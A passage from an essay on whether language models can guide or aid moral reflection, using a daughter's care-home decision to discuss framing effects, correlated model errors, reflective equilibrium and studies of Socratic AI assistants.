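This seems to favour people, but people don't err independently either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. The wording of a question is one such common cause. Suppose that each person is right 80% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. If someone picks a wording at random, each person is right 60% of the time on average. How well a majority does then depends on how the wordings are handed out:

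| Who answers | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 60% |
| 101 people, each given a wording at random | 98% |
| 101 people, all given the same randomly chosen wording | 51% |
| One model that gives the same answer 101 times | 60% |

If everyone reads the good wording, the majority is almost certainly right, but if everyone reads the bad one, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. The crowd then does worse than a single person. So human advisers lose their advantage if the daughter tells them all the same one-sided story. They keep more of it if she describes the choice differently to each, or if they know her father and don't depend on her description.

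She might instead ask several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this adds. Nine models from seven developers' families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

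Kohli found that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences, or about twice as many as panels of models. The comparison favors people more than it seems to, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The method can therefore detect errors that the models share, but not a framing effect that nearly everyone has.

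Other estimates for models are a little higher. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate models were more strongly related, even when the models came from different companies. Neither study concerned moral advice, where the correlations could be quite different. But if models' errors are positively correlated as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model, some error will remain however many models take part.

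If the daughter asks only one adviser, not 101, it makes no difference to her whether other people's advisers make the same mistake. A friend who is right 60% of the time is no better for her than a model that is right equally often. Shared error matters when she wants a second opinion, because a second chatbot may well make the same mistake as the first, while her sister and the social worker may make different ones.

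If a thousand families each ask a different friend about a care home, one friend's odd habit affects one family. If they all ask the same model, and it tends to answer "no", then everyone who asks whether it would be wrong to move a parent is nudged toward the move. The average error rate could be the same, but families who asked the model would find that their neighbours had received the same advice, and might take this as a sign that the advice was good.

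### A bias that people don't share

People and models both favour inaction in many moral dilemmas, though the bias is stronger in models. But people hardly show the models' lean toward "no", which arguably makes it worse. The daughter knows what it's like to be swayed by a sad story, so she can make allowances for a friend who has just heard one. She has no experience of preferring an answer because it contains the word "no", and it probably won't occur to her that her adviser might. Cheung similarly worries that people may not realise a chatbot's advice can depend on superficial features of their question.

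However, people aren't very good at recognising even their own biases. The philosophers who knew about framing effects were as susceptible to them as their colleagues. A shared bias can also be harder to catch, because the bad advice will seem right to the person receiving it. If the same description of a fall would sway both the daughter and her friend, neither will notice the error in the other's judgment.

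Suppose the daughter and her adviser are each wrong about a fifth of yes-or-no questions. If they share all their errors, they will always agree and will both be wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They will disagree 32% of the time, which gives the daughter a reason to think again, and when they agree they will be right about 94% of the time. An adviser with unfamiliar faults can therefore be more useful than one with the daughter's own, as long as she also forms her own judgment. If she just does what the adviser recommends, she will be wrong a fifth of the time either way.

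Unfamiliar biases do seem worse in another respect. Some human biases are by-products of rules that usually work. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding whether to keep a bias partly by how well it performs in the world. A preference for inaction could perform well in some settings, since people who don't understand a situation often do harm by interfering. It's hard to think of a setting in which the label "(B)" is a good reason to choose an option, but a model that Oh and Demberg tested behaved almost as if it were one.

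The daughter could learn to check for such biases even though she can't feel them. Asking the question both ways is a start but may not be enough. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent models on twenty moral dilemmas, separately varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, the order of the options and the labels for the answers. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their position rather than the models' moral views. But several of the newest models barely changed their answers when the question was reversed, and still leaned toward one kind of verdict in a way the usual reversal test couldn't reveal. Asking the models to reason changed these biases but didn't remove them.

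Huang also found a fairly simple workaround, which was to have the models state their decisions in ordinary prose and have a second model record them. The results agreed well with a separate measure that used graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the question's format. The daughter might get a steadier answer if she asked the model to describe how strong the case for moving her father is, instead of asking for a "yes" or a "no". This wouldn't help with framing effects that come from how she tells the story.

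### How far parity goes

The parity argument defeats one quick way of dismissing AI guides. Anyone who rules out a model as an adviser to the daughter simply because its verdicts sometimes change with the wording must also rule out her friends, her doctor and most moral philosophers.

It doesn't follow that the model is a good adviser. Someone persuaded by steps 1 and 3 could reject step 2 and trust everybody less, which would be a reasonable response to some of the evidence. If the daughter has learned to ask a chatbot the same question in two ways, she might do the same with her social worker. The argument is also no defense of a model whose verdicts flip much more often than a human adviser's would. To find out whether a particular model's do, researchers would have to put the same pairs of differently worded questions to the model and to the kind of people users would otherwise ask.

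A model that advises millions of people should arguably also meet a higher standard than a friend, even if framing changes their advice equally often. We tolerate a friend's quirks partly because other people have different friends, so the same quirks don't affect everyone's advice. This is a reason for developers to fix a model's framing effects and for users to get some of their advice elsewhere, even if the model is slightly less sensitive to framing than the average person.

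The argument gives no support to treating a model's verdict as settling what the daughter values. She has the authority to settle that herself, and she doesn't lose it by being sensitive to framing, because it never depended on her being reliable. If she disagrees with the model after thinking the matter through, her own sensitivity to framing gives her no reason to defer to it.

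## Does endorsing a preference on reflection require consistency?

The daughter has the final say over her own values even if her answers vary with the wording. But if she thinks about the care home for weeks and her answers still vary, it isn't clear what she would have endorsed. If she has no consistent preference, it would be odd to fault a guide for failing to find one.

### Four demands

People who ask for consistency may be asking for any of four things:

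| Demand | What violates it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-contradiction | Endorsing two judgments that can't both be true | "All things considered, Dad should move" and "All things considered, Dad should stay" |
| Invariance | Giving different verdicts under equivalent framings | Accepting a care home where "9 in 10 residents avoid a serious fall" and rejecting it when "1 in 10 has one" |
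| Like treatment | Giving different verdicts on cases that differ in nothing relevant | Telling a friend to move her father, but keeping your own at home in the same circumstances |
| Stability | Changing a verdict over time when nothing relevant has changed | Favouring the move on Monday and opposing it on Thursday |

A flip violates invariance by definition. It also violates like treatment, because two equivalent framings describe the same case, so there is no relevant difference between them. But someone can violate like treatment without violating invariance. For example, she may be harder on her friend than on herself no matter how the question is worded.

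A person violates non-contradiction only by holding both verdicts at once, so giving different verdicts under different framings isn't enough. Each student in the original disease experiment gave only one answer, so none of them contradicted themselves. Similarly, a model that recommends the move in one conversation and opposes it in another hasn't endorsed both verdicts in either conversation. The daughter would contradict herself only if she accepted both answers.

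Stability is the weakest of the four demands on someone who is still reflecting, since she visits the care home partly because it might change her mind. A flip between wordings also doesn't by itself show instability, because a model might always recommend the move under one wording and always oppose it under the other. Its self-disagreement within each wording would then be zero.

### Conflict at the start, fit at the end

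Reflective equilibrium lets people start with considered judgments that conflict, and the conflicts prompt them to revise. Rawls described the method this way, and so did Norman Daniels, who developed its wide version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought people have considered judgments at every level of generality. So the daughter's conflict might be between two verdicts about her father, or between one of those verdicts and her belief that people should keep their promises.

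Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned reflective equilibrium into a formal model that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, along with the arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can never accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can conflict less obviously, for instance if one implies that another is false. A *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be consistent from the start. Its *content* is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

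The model scores each combination of theory and commitments on three measures:

- **Account** is how well the theory and the commitments match. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which she has no view.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles.
- **Faithfulness** is how far the current commitments preserve the starting ones. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

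If *N* is the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation once, the measures are:

account = 1 − (total penalty / *N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the theory's content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (number of starting commitments dropped or denied / *N*)²

The overall score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

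The three weights add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their examples. The model first finds the theory that gives the highest *Z* for the person's current commitments. It then finds the commitments that give the highest *Z* for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. *Z* never falls, and the process always ends.

### The daughter's judgments as a formal example

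Suppose the daughter's topic contains six sentences:

- **Safety:** Dad's safety should decide how he lives.
- **Promise:** My promise to Dad should decide where he lives.
- **Move:** Dad should move to the care home.
- **Stay:** Dad should stay in his house.
- **Cooking:** Dad should stop cooking alone.
- **Driving:** Dad should stop driving.

Assume that Safety implies Move, Cooking and Driving, that Promise implies Stay, and that Move implies "not Stay". After reading about falls one day and looking through family photographs the next, she starts out committed to Move, Stay, Cooking and Driving. Move and Stay can't both be true, but the model allows this because Stay isn't the direct negation of Move.

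The best theory for these commitments has Safety as its only principle. It implies three of the four and contradicts the fourth, Stay. It also implies Safety itself and "not Promise", and she has no view on either yet. The total penalty is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/6)², or about 0.929. The model then revises her commitments to fit the theory. She gives up Stay, accepts everything else that Safety implies, and changes nothing further.

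| Principle and commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, with all four starting commitments | 0.929 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Safety, with everything it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Promise, with everything it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.975 |

No other combination scores higher than the second row, but this result depends on the weights. If she accepted everything else that Safety implies but kept Stay, she would lose αA/36 on account, whereas she loses αF/36 on faithfulness by giving Stay up. So if faithfulness had more weight than account, the highest-scoring combination would still contain the conflict between Move and Stay.

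Beisbart and colleagues rule out such an outcome by counting the highest-scoring combination as a reflective equilibrium only if its theory and commitments are also consistent with each other. If faithfulness had more weight than account, the daughter would have no reflective equilibrium from this starting point. Because the model requires consistency by definition, it doesn't show that careful reflection always removes conflicts.

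The model also settles her conflict in a rather crude way. It selects Safety because Safety explains three of her judgments and Promise explains only one, even if she feels more strongly about the promise than about the other three judgments combined. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how firmly a person holds each commitment, and say it would be easy to add. In one of their examples, the starting commitments support two theories equally well, and the model picks one at random.

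### The case for requiring consistency

The daughter is reflecting because she has to decide where her father will live. If she ends up endorsing both "all things considered, he should move" and "all things considered, he should stay", either choice will go against a judgment she still endorses, so her reflection hasn't helped her decide.

If she endorses the move, she is endorsing a particular future for her father, with a certain bedroom, staff and risk of falling. That future is the same whether a brochure mentions the residents who fall or the ones who don't. If her approval disappears when she reads the other brochure, even though she knows both contain the same facts, she seems to have approved of a description rather than the future it described.

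This argument assumes she knows that the two descriptions are equivalent. If she doesn't, she might endorse the move under one description and reject it under the other without reasoning badly, though she would not do so if she were informed. The argument also allows her to feel differently as she reads each brochure, as long as she can reach one overall verdict with both in mind.

The two arguments support non-contradiction and invariance for overall verdicts, but neither gives much support to like treatment. If the daughter would move her friend's father but keep her own at home, she can act on both judgments, which concern different futures. Someone who wanted her to treat the two men alike would have to show that nothing relevant distinguishes them.

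### Reasons to doubt it

The philosopher Niko Kolodny questions whether people have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose the daughter accepts both Move and Stay. She could satisfy a demand for coherence by giving up either one, but her reasons for and against each may determine which she should give up. If the risk of falls outweighs everything on the other side, she should give up Stay whether or not she also accepts Move. The demand for coherence then seems to add nothing to the reasons she already had.

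Even if Kolodny is right, the conflict between her two judgments is a useful warning. If only one of them has enough support, holding both means she has made a mistake somewhere. Likewise, if a case has one right answer and a guide's answer changes with the framing, the guide must be wrong under at least one framing.

Moral dilemmas raise another doubt. The daughter may conclude that she should move her father and still feel bound by her promise when she does. But she can have strong reasons both to keep him at home and to move him without contradicting herself. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral principles are consistent as long as there is some possible situation in which people could obey all of them. If her father were safe in his own house, the daughter could protect him and keep her promise, so by this standard her principles are consistent even though she can't follow both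 in her actual situation.

Some philosophers hold that in a real dilemma a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. If they are right, consistent principles may not give her a single verdict, and a guide that always supplied one would hide the problem. The guide could still describe the dilemma the same way each time she asked.

### Unsettled preferences are not inconsistent ones

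After careful thought, the daughter might have no overall preference between the care home and her father's house. In the formal model, she would then accept neither Move nor Stay, which is allowed because people needn't take a view on every sentence. Someone with inconsistent preferences would instead accept both.

Having no settled preference and having inconsistent preferences can lead to the same choices. A woman with no settled preference might say "move" on Monday and "stay" on Thursday because she has to say something. A woman with inconsistent preferences might give the same answers because each seems clearly right on the day. The difference should show when each woman sees her two answers together. The first can say she would accept either, but the second has to give up a preference.

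A sequence of choices can be unreasonable even if the person making them has no settled preference. Suppose the care home charges a non-refundable deposit of £500. If the daughter pays it, cancels, and pays again, she has spent £1,000 on a place she could have had for £500. She has a good reason to avoid this even if she doesn't mind where her father lives.

Consistency principles may also play a different role for someone whose preferences are unsettled. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) emphasises that people construct their preferences. He treats the standard analysis of a decision, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, as an argument by analogy with a gambler's problem. The analogy may not be convincing in a given case, and other arguments are sometimes better. On this view, a daughter who adopts a consistent rule to settle the matter might be forming a preference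 rather than uncovering one she already had.

A predictor should be able to report any of these outcomes. It might estimate a 60% chance that she will come to prefer the move, a 10% chance that she will prefer her father to stay, and a 30% chance that she will remain torn or unsettled. These estimates are coherent even if her preferences are not, so her inconsistency wouldn't justify estimates that flip when the question is reframed.

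### What people do when they see the conflict

Economists have tested whether people want to be consistent once they notice that they haven't been. Most of these experiments concern gambles, and the best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version, someone draws one of 100 lottery tickets and makes two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D:

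| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical, so it seems anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. The statistician Leonard Savage made this principle part of his theory of rational choice. He first chose A and D, then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

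Other people often don't follow Savage's example. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people who had violated the principle an argument for following it, but violations persisted. The experiment had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result with real payments. They first explained six principles of choice, or axioms, and asked participants whether they wanted each one used to make a relevant choice for them. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. Participants wanted the axioms about 85% of the time. They wanted deliberately bad rules, which reversed the axioms, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

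The participants then chose between gambles, and those who had asked for an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between an axiom they wanted and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in just over a third.

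Later work makes this look less like a general wish to be consistent. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each axiom separately. People were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its reversed version for only two of the six, and Savage's kind of principle was not one of them. The two were transitivity and the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires that if you choose A when B and C are also available, you still choose A when B is the only alternative.

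Bayle and colleagues then tested the irrelevant-alternatives axiom on 451 people online. Those who had asked for the axiom and violated it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The corresponding averages in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. The online result may partly reflect inattention, since 78% of participants asked for the axiom and 51% for the reversed rule, so at least 29% asked for both.

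In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out bad rules, because comparing an axiom with an absurd alternative might make the axiom look more attractive. They also chose gambles that gave participants a possible reason to violate the axioms, and let them revise all their decisions, including those that didn't conflict. About 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that participants kept their choices and ended up not wanting the axiom. The rest were mistakes that participants corrected.

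Regret is one possible reason for an intentional violation. In one of their problems, two gambles each have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance. The first seems plainly better. However, on a fifth of the tickets it pays nothing while the second pays €30, and someone might choose the second to avoid finding out that they had missed the €30. (For this type of problem, though, intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes, as they did for the other three axioms.)

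In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, Ferreira distinguishes two sources of inconsistent behaviour: preferences that people endorse, and preferences that they don't identify with, which lead to choices they regard as mistakes. If he is right, an outsider can't tell from the inconsistency alone which choices a person would take back.

Most of these experiments come closer to testing like treatment than invariance. A and B are different gambles from C and D, so a person might find a difference that matters to her, such as giving up a guaranteed million. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) came closer to testing invariance. They showed people their own inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions and let them reconsider. As Herweg and colleagues report, people who had answered the same problem separately in two frames tended to revise towards consistency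 when they saw both frames together. This is some evidence that people want invariance more than they want to obey every axiom about risk.

None of these experiments asked people to reconcile their own moral verdicts. The closest was Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, in which participants told to reflect were *less* likely to rate two trolley cases alike. This doesn't necessarily mean that reflection made them less consistent, because some may have decided that pushing a person differs from flipping a switch. A better moral test would show the daughter both of her own verdicts and let her change either, explain why the cases differ, or leave the conflict unresolved.

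The unresolved conflicts suggest that showing people an inconsistency often isn't enough to remove it. They are weaker evidence that reflective endorsement doesn't require consistency, because participants had only a short session to think about gambles for modest sums, and some may not have understood the axioms well enough to see the conflict. A guide that assumed the daughter would make her judgments consistent as soon as she noticed a conflict would probably be wrong about her.

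### Consistent and wrong

A model could always recommend leaving things as they are. If the daughter's father were at home, it would advise her to keep him there, however she worded the question and however often she asked, so its flip rate and self-disagreement would both be zero. But if he had gone into the care home for a fortnight after a fall, it would advise her to leave him there, even if his needs and wishes were the same, because its advice depends only on where he is staying.

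The model could defend this with a consistent principle, that people should never change an existing arrangement. So it passes every consistency test unless someone has already decided that the existing arrangement is irrelevant. The daughter would probably reject the principle after a few minutes' thought. A model that flipped its answer in a tenth of cases but otherwise matched her considered views would be a much better guide.

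*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a related point with the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could turn towards one instead. A car biased towards inaction will stay on course, but neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. The article warns that people may mistake a model without cognitive biases for an impartial one.

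Critics have raised the same problem for reflective equilibrium. Richard Brandt worried that the method might do little more than rearrange people's moral prejudices. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who sincerely judges that people are sometimes required to kill at random, and who adjusts his other views to fit this judgment. He could apply the method correctly and reach equilibrium, yet his view is plainly unreasonable.

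The formal model makes this worry precise. Suppose a man starts with the principle that old people's wishes never count, and already accepts everything that follows from it and nothing else. His theory accounts for all his commitments, has a single principle and requires him to give up nothing, so he gets the maximum score of 1. The daughter, who cares about both her father's safety and her promise to him, can reach only 0.997. He scores higher only because her starting commitments conflicted.

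Defenders of the method can reply that Beisbart and colleagues modelled the narrow version, and that in the wide version the man would also have to consider background beliefs, such as evidence about how much people with dementia still care where they live. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that a reflective equilibrium has to be more than a coherent position. Beisbart and colleagues discuss one further requirement, that the starting commitments have some credibility of their own. This would exclude the man's prejudice only if we could explain why it has no such credibility, and we would need something besides consistency to do that.

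Even if everyone started with reasonable commitments, consistency wouldn't lead them all to the same view. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

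## Could a language model help people reflect without supplying the verdict?

If people who reflect carefully can reach different views, nobody can tell the daughter where reflection leads in general, so she has to reflect for herself. But a model might help her do that. When she asked about the care home, it gave her two opposite recommendations, but its reasons were compatible: her father would be safer in the home, she is exhausted, he is used to his own rooms, and he is afraid of strangers. If she had ignored both recommendations and kept the reasons, she would have had the start of a useful list of things to consider.

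### Who does what

Reflective equilibrium breaks down into steps, and a model could contribute to each of them. How much it matters that the model's own verdicts change with the wording depends on the step:

| Step | What the model could do | What the daughter has to do | Damage if the model's verdicts are framing-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect judgments | Put the case in several wordings and record her answers | Judge each version | Little, if the model keeps its verdict out of it |
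| Screen them | Ask about haste, tiredness and self-interest; point out answers that changed with the wording | Decide which answers she still trusts | Little |
| Propose principles | Suggest several that would explain her judgments | Accept, amend or reject them | Some: it may suggest mostly principles that fit its verdict of the moment |
| Test them on new cases | Invent cases where a principle has a surprising result | Judge the cases | Some: it may look for trouble on one side only |
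| Bring in facts and theories | Find and explain evidence and rival moral theories | Check the important facts and weigh them | Some: it may select one-sidedly, and she may not notice |
| Revise | Show which judgments conflict and what each way out would cost | Choose what to give up | Serious if it recommends a choice, little if it lists the options fairly |

The first two steps turn spontaneous reactions into considered judgments, which Brophy describes as a kind of filtering. A model can help here without taking a position on care homes, because it only has to compare the daughter's answers with each other. If she calls the move wrong under one wording and acceptable under another, the model can point this out even if its own verdict would also have changed with the wording.

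A strict filter would exclude all her judgments about her father's case, though, because she never makes them from a neutral position. The model could instead ask her about a friend's father, and then whether anything about her own father makes his case different.

The next three steps are harder because the model has to choose what to offer, and countless principles fit any small set of judgments. After a question about *moving* her father, a model that tends to answer "no" may suggest mostly principles that favour the move.

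Choosing which facts to present raises the same problem. Brophy explains that Norman Daniels wanted background theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgments they help to test. Evidence about falls is a fair test of the daughter's view only if nobody picked it to fit a conclusion. A model that looked for facts to support its latest verdict would fail this condition even if every fact were true.

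One remedy is for the model to list the considerations twice, once for each wording, and merge the lists. The merged list keeps considerations that appeared under only one wording, whereas opposite verdicts would cancel out.

### A session about the care home

In an invented session, the daughter describes her situation and asks the model not to recommend anything. The model writes out both questions for her to answer before it comments, whether it would be wrong to move her father and whether it would be wrong not to. She answers "yes" to both, feeling that she will wrong him whatever she does.

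When the model's questions turn to her sleep and recent events, she says she has been up since four, when she smelled gas and found her father at the stove. So she stops, and two days later she answers the earlier questions again without looking at her first answers. Her answers are the same, although she is now less sure that not moving him would be wrong. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the conflict.

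The model then shows her two answers side by side, with questions about what would make each option wrong and why she is more sure about one than the other. She writes that moving her father is something she would be doing to him, whereas a fall at home would be something that happened.

The model writes out the principle this suggests, that harm she causes by acting is worse than harm she allows by leaving things alone. She still likes the principle after the model adds some background theory, that people favour inaction in many moral dilemmas and may be wrong to do so.

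The next step is a counterexample. Suppose her father stays in the care home for a fortnight while she has an operation, and when she recovers, he asks to go home. Now leaving him there means not acting, and fetching him is an act that exposes him to the stairs and the stove. Should she be more reluctant to fetch him than to leave him? She says she would fetch him the same day, so the difference between acting and not acting can't be what was bothering her.

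She decides that her promise that he could stay in his house explains her reaction to both cases. The model gives her another case. Suppose he no longer recognised the house and spent every evening asking someone to take him home. Would the promise still be a reason to keep him there? After some thought, she says no, because she made the promise when the house was where he felt safe. Her new principle is that he should live where he feels at home unless the danger is serious.

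The model then lists some facts that would bear on her principle, such as whether a cut-off valve and a night carer would make the house safe enough, whether her father still finds his way around it in the dark, and how he reacts to a day at the care home. It can explain what a home safety assessment involves, but she has to get most of the answers from his doctor and from watching him.

She concludes that he should stay for now, with a carer at night, and that she will reconsider if he stops recognising the house. When the model shows her the original questions again, she answers that it would be wrong to move him at the moment and not wrong to leave him where he is. Her answers are now consistent, and she knows what would change them. Another daughter could go through the same session and decide to move her father because the gas had already made the danger serious enough.

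If she had asked this model for its verdict at any point, it might still have answered "no" to both questions. She could reach her conclusion anyway, because it rests on what she thought about the fortnight in the care home and the house he no longer recognised. When she relied on the model for the verdict, she got two "no"s and nothing to help her choose between them.

### Advisers and questioners

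Philosophers were proposing machines for this kind of work before today's chatbots existed. According to *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers sort the proposals into three groups. In "exhaustive" proposals, the machine supplies a finished moral judgment. In "auxiliary" proposals, it starts from the user's values. The third group is Lara and Deckers's own "Socratic assistant".

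The best-known auxiliary proposal is Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017). They start from apps that find a cheap restaurant nearby and imagine one that also considers the user's moral principles, such as a commitment to animal welfare. The user could state her principles, or the app could infer them by asking what she thinks is right in various situations. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A panel of moral experts would set some basic limits, so that nobody could use it to plan a murder.

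This is closest to a predictor, because the advice depends on the user's values rather than the machine's. But it works out what her *present* principles imply, and she might not endorse those principles once she sees what follows from them. If the daughter entered "keep your promises", the adviser would presumably tell her to keep her father at home, and she might never ask what the promise was for. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes the related criticism that such proposals overlook how often people's values change and how often people don't recognise their own values.

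Giubilini and Savulescu expect the adviser to give answers that users find hard to accept, and they think this would help people reach reflective equilibrium. A user who wants to be a utilitarian might learn that she should give half her income to charity. She could use that answer as an aid to reflection, and decide to give a third instead or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all.

Surprising advice from a language model can help someone reflect on her principles only if it follows from them. If the model gave that advice because her question contained the word "not", she might give up a good principle to accommodate a quirk of the model. Giubilini and Savulescu avoid this problem by defining their adviser as one that always gives the same output for the same principles, relevant facts and type of request. Language models that change their verdicts when someone moves the instructions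 to the system prompt don't meet this condition.

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara objects that the user of such an adviser has little to do after choosing her values. She only accepts or refuses what the machine recommends, and she doesn't need to understand its reasoning. Lara and Deckers had proposed a Socratic assistant in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019). With this assistant, the user instead gives a tentative answer first, and the machine questions it. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, the machine would help with evidence, concepts and logic, make users aware of their own limitations, and advise them on how to carry out their decisions.

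Lara's expanded version of the Socratic assistant, SocrAI, would also monitor whether the user was tired or hungry, or the room too hot or noisy, which would automate part of the screening step. He intends it as an aid to reflection that is neutral about moral values but strict about how people argue for them. He admits that not everyone will enjoy this. The people Socrates questions in Plato's early dialogues often become tense and hostile, so Lara prefers the later image of Socrates as a midwife, who helps others give birth to ideas and claims no wisdom of his own. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) similarly argues that moral advisers should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do.

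*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) describes a system that builds wide reflective equilibrium into joint work by a person and a program. Its example is a negotiator who wants a fair deal, which could mean that each side gets an equal share, or a share in proportion to what it contributed or what it needs. The program can calculate measures of fairness and flag anything that looks wrong. Either partner can ask the other for an explanation, but the person has the final say over any change.

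Brophy uses reflective equilibrium for a different purpose, to describe and improve how developers train language models. He compares a model's raw training text to people's unfiltered moral reactions, and human ratings of its answers to considered judgments. The model's learned behaviour corresponds to moral principles, and the written rules that guide its training correspond to background theories. Brophy stresses that the developers do the reflecting, since the model has no beliefs to revise.

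His proposal therefore doesn't assign the machine any of the three roles, and a model trained his way could serve in each. If the daughter adopted its verdict as her own, it would be an oracle that other people had reflected on carefully. He also suggests having several models, each representing a different moral theory, debate a case to test their reasoning. This could be adapted for an aid, so that the daughter could read such a debate about her father and decide for herself which arguments convinced her.

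### What the tests measured

Researchers have begun to test language models as moral assistants. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with two tasks and ran 18 open models on it. The first task involves reasoning from a general value, such as loyalty, to what it requires in a particular situation. The second involves reasoning about whether an action's consequences satisfy that requirement. The tasks correspond roughly to proposing a principle and applying it to a case.

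The researchers used two versions of GPT-4o to generate dilemmas and arguments, and people with at least graduate-level education rated the arguments. The tested models rated the same arguments and wrote their own. Another model, trained on the human ratings, scored those new arguments.

Models did better at applying requirements than at deriving them. When models wrote their own arguments, Gemma 3 12B did best, with 98% approved for applying requirements and 80% for deriving them, but 14 of the 18 models had at most about 55% approved for deriving them. These percentages are rough because the model that graded the arguments matched the human ratings only 75% of the time on each task. The gap was also large when models rated existing arguments, where the best accuracy was 71% for applying requirements and 42% for deriving them. Some of that gap comes from the rating scales, which had two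 options for applying requirements and five for deriving them.

This is mildly encouraging for an aid, since the daughter can reject a badly derived principle. But the benchmark scored only the models' text. Nobody used the arguments to make a decision, so the results don't show whether reading them would improve anyone's reflection.

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares four personas for a moral assistant and reports a sample of *N* = 360. The sample consists of model replies rather than human participants, with three replies in each of 120 conversations (five models × four personas × six dilemmas). The formulas for the averages use one score per dilemma for each model and persona, so the comparison seems to rest on 120 scores for each quality rather than 360.

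The researchers played the user from a script. They presented a dilemma, expressed some resistance (for instance, saying they felt too terrible to decide), and then asked what the model would choose in their place. Two trained coders scored about a fifth of the conversations together, and the principal researcher scored the rest alone. They used seven-point scales for six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, constructive challenge and neutrality about values.

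| Persona | Average score | Final score, after adjusting for evenness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socratic | 5.95 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel (warm and supportive) | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Virtue exemplar (a mixture of the other three) | 5.64 | 5.36 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 3.13 |

The Socratic persona had the highest average, and the virtue exemplar came first overall only because Wu and colleagues multiplied each average by a measure of how even the six scores were. They had instructed the virtue exemplar to combine the other personas' strengths, so its even scores aren't surprising. They also conclude that the Socratic persona is better at eliciting reflection in existential dilemmas, but the only "user" was a script. Like the benchmark, the study measured the quality of the models' text.

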